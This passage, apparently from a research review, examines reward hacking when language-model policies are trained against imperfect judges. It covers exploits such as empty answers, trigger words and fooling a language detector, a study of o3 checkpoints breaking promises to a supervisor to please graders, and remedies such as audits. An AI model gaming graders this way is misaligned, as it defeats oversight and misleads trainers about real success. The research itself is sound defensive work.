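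| | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures written in the style | Almost none | Half | All |
| True success rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average reward | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Success rate after the old correction | 20% | 60% | 100% |

At the end, the old correction gives (0.90 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 1, or 100% success, although the policy has not improved. The judge has not changed either, so rerunning it on runs labeled before training would still give an FPR of 0.30. But on the policy's current outputs, J has fallen from 0.60 to 0, so the reward no longer favors success over failure.

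Correcting the rewards during training wouldn't prevent this, because the backward correction would give a failure in that style an average reward of 1, the same as a success.

### Random and systematic errors compared

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They took the true results from an exact checker and added one kind of error at a time. The models solved 21% and 16% of problems before training, and the table shows their accuracy on new problems afterwards.

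| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common math format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
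| Accepts anything that contains a certain word linked to computer code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, as the theory in the previous section predicts. Systematic rejections had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, but Qwen and OLMo both still learned arithmetic. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repeated words that fooled the language detector.

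Systematic acceptances did much more damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer within about 50 steps. Almost all attempts then had the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from. The word linked to code had a worse effect, because the models began to write code-like text with an invented result and lost the ability to solve the problems.

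The FPR at the start of training did not predict how much false positives harmed the final results. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of acceptable approximate answers, so that the checker accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. This lowered the initial FPR but made the final results worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the one-sided range pushed the model's answers consistently in one direction.

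The main patterns held across three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But the task was simple arithmetic, and the researchers designed the errors themselves.

### Which errors a policy finds

A policy can only learn to repeat something it already produces occasionally. To study this, Egashira and colleagues chose 51 three-word phrases and trained a separate model for each, with a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. They compared the results with two measurements taken before training: how often the phrase appeared, and its conditional advantage. The conditional advantage is the average GRPO advantage that answers with the phrase would get from a perfect checker. It is positive if those answers are correct more often than others. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

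| Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases typical of correct answers spread along with those answers until the checker accepted almost everything, and learning stalled. A common phrase typical of wrong answers took over the outputs and ruined the model. A rarer one usually disappeared, because the model learned to solve the problems before it learned to use the phrase.

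How often an exploit earns the reward also matters. In another test, the word linked to code worked only some of the time. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and when it worked 50% of the time, the models did not exploit it. A correct answer always earned the reward, so solving the problem probably earned more reward on average than using the word.

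Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined frequency and reward into a single measure that a trainer can calculate in advance:

exposure = attempts per training step × share of attempts with the pattern × chance that the judge accepts the pattern

With 256 attempts per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of attempts and has a 60% chance of acceptance will be accepted about 3.1 times per step on average. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of attempts and has a 90% chance of acceptance will be accepted about 0.7 times per step, so the policy will probably exploit the more common pattern first.

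One experiment trained a small model on math problems with seven different language-model judges. The policy exploited a judge in 12 of 36 runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest false positive rate in only 6.

All 12 were runs on hard problems. On these, a false acceptance is often the only rewarded attempt in its group, so GRPO gives it an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. This is a concern for agents, which often train on tasks they rarely complete.

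The experiment shows which weakness a policy is likely to exploit first, but not how often a policy would find one without help. The model's natural outputs almost never contained the patterns (19 of 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples that contained them.

### Exploits of real judges

Some policies have learned to exploit weaknesses in real judges without this kind of preparation. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the same opening phrase with no answer after it, because the judge accepted that phrase. In another study, training on competition math collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. The policy mostly learned to submit empty answers, usually within about 170 steps.

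Other exploits look like ordinary mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on grade-school math with judges that had no reference answers. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, the judges' FPR started between 0.16 and 0.56 and rose to between 0.47 and 0.99 later in training. No pairing improved accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points.

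In one pairing, the judge accepted 57% of the model's answers to new problems before training and 91% after 150 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Many of the accepted answers were fluent solutions with one mistake. For example, one set out every step correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

As a control, Wang trained the same models with correct rewards. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards caused its lack of progress when it trained on them. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with correct rewards.

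Not every systematic error leads to exploitation. In Zhang's study, cited earlier, faulty test suites raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps. The policy apparently couldn't learn to produce more of them, since each test suite missed different mistakes. In another study Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers built eight biases into judges. Policies exploited six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

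Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. The evidence supports this for math and short programs, but several of the main results come from a single policy and judge.

### Agents trained on judge verdicts

Three studies from 2026 trained computer-use agents on the verdicts of language-model judges. The survey covers none of them, though two came out before its search ended.

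In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of exploitation. They trained two agents on desktop and browser tasks from OSWorld, and also checked every training run with the benchmark's own rules. With an existing judge, CUAJudge, the share of runs the judge accepted rose by 30.1 points during training, but the share that passed the rules rose by only 5.1. With their own judge, SeekJudge, those shares rose by 13.7 and 9.5 points. SeekJudge looks for the decisive screenshot and examines it separately, instead of reading many screenshots at once.

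On test tasks, agents trained with SeekJudge also did best:

| Source of reward | Average test success |
|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 29.8% |
| Benchmark's rules | 26.5% |
| CUAJudge | 24.8% |
| OS-Themis (another judge) | 24.1% |

SeekJudge leads the rules by 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. Greater accuracy may not be the only reason for the lead, because SeekJudge also gives partial credit and scores individual steps. Each of the three areas had only 12 to 24 test tasks.

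In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with a judge that can inspect files and settings before deciding. Before training, the agent solved 123 of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts. It solved 132 after training with this judge, and 128 after training with the same system when the judge was only prompted, without special training. The differences are small, and the agent had trained on 206 of the tasks.

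The judge agreed with the benchmark on 81.4% of training runs and had a false negative rate of 4.6%, so most of its errors were probably false acceptances. These averages don't show whether false acceptances became more common during training.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) used a judge that saw only the final screenshot. They measured its error rates once and applied the backward correction throughout training. The table shows success rates for agents trained separately for each operating system.

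| Benchmark | Before training | Uncorrected reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Even the uncorrected judge helped, so a judge with exploitable errors can still be useful for a limited amount of training. The advantage of the correction may come from larger updates or random variation between runs, as may the gains from corrections in the previous section. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches different screens.

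### Models that learn to side with the grader

The experiments above mostly involve policies that find a weakness by chance and then keep exploiting it. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

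They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward completing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies coding tasks that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when graders reward completion | Promises broken when graders reward honesty | Difference |
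|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behavior depended much more on what it believed graders wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also increasingly followed the coding style they thought graders preferred over the one they thought users or developers preferred. This trend was weak or absent when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader.

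The study didn't test whether these models would exploit a particular judge's errors. But it suggests a limit to predictions based on exposure, which assume that a policy already produces a pattern by chance. A model that reasons about its grader could deliberately try an exploit that an audit of its earlier outputs wouldn't have revealed.

### Remedies and what each was tested on

In the study where policies learned to submit empty answers, Gupta and Joshi fine-tuned the judge on short inputs that had fooled it. They report that this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. But a new search found other inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, and the test covered only one pairing of policy and judge.

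*OSReward* applied a similar idea to computer-use agents. It found that 27 judges all tended to accept runs in which the agent wrongly declared success, and it trained new judges to avoid this error. It reports that the improvement carried over to other benchmarks. That is useful for scoring agents, but a judge faces a harder test when a policy is trained against it.

**Structural checks.** Developers can also change what the checker tests. On logic puzzles, some models learned to list the expected answers instead of finding the underlying rule. Gupta and Joshi report that testing the models' rules on an equivalent version of the puzzle kept the reward close to true success. Such checks work only for the weakness they target. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a policy exploited, the policy exploited another 10 to 20 steps later.

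*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes checks for systems that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts. Fixed rules can overrule the judge, and the test set includes tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. In one case, agents had a 100% pass rate because they had found stored answers, but their real pass rate was 68%. The paper reports one developer's experience, which did not involve reinforcement learning.

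Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. Doing so every tenth step was enough that most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. The models still learned the trick, but once the faulty checker accepted every attempt, its rewards stopped having an effect and the models learned only from the exact checker. Preventing collapse required using the exact checker every second step.

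If a 500-step run has 256 attempts per step, checking all the attempts at every tenth step requires 12,800 trusted verdicts in total, and checking them at every second step requires 64,000. Producing that many verdicts is practical for a script but not for human experts.

Wang found that, within each model family, policies fooled larger judges less, but the strongest judge still accepted about half of all wrong answers later in training.

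### Auditing the policy's current outputs

People can't label enough runs to replace the judge, but they can check whether its rewards still reflect real success. At the end of the opening example, a typical random audit of 100 current attempts would contain 72 accepted failures and 2 rejected successes. Prediction-powered inference then corrects the judge's acceptance rate of 0.90 to 0.90 + (2 − 72) / 100 = 0.20, the true success rate. Gupta and Joshi don't include repeated human audits among the mitigation methods they compare, so the case for such audits rests mainly on this kind of calculation.

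If the average reward rises while audits show a widening gap between reward and true success, the judge's error rates must have changed. With constant error rates, the reward rises by J times the increase in true success, so it can't rise by more than true success does. For the example's judge, real progress from 20% to 40% would raise the reward from 0.42 to 0.54 and shrink the gap from 22 points to 14.

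CUAJudge clearly failed this test, since its acceptance rate rose about six times as much as the success rate did. SeekJudge's acceptance rate also rose slightly more than the success rate, which could mean that it became more lenient or that the benchmark's rules missed some successes.

Audits of moderate size can detect exploitation before it is complete. In the opening example, the gap grows from 22 points at the start to 46 points halfway through. With 100 labels per audit, the standard error of that 24-point change is about 7 points, so the audits would usually detect it. With only 20 labels, the standard error would be about 16 points, and the change could easily be due to chance.

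In Wang's experiments, the judge's false positive rate typically rose 30% of the way from its starting value to 100% within 13 to 49 steps, so an audit every few hundred steps would have come too late. Saving a random sample of outputs at every step would let a team go back and find when the gap began to widen.

The audited runs can also help repair the judge. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes WebRL, a web agent whose developers train its reward model on the policy's current runs so that the judge keeps up as the policy changes. The survey still describes robustness under long training as an open problem. After any such repair, the team needs a new audit to measure the judge's error rates.

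A stronger language model may not be a safe substitute for human auditors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a policy trained with one judge also learned to fool the more capable judge that the researchers used as their standard.

Training can keep helping while the gap widens. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the FPR had already risen by that 30% before accuracy on the training problems peaked. A team should therefore decide when to stop based on whether audited success is still rising.
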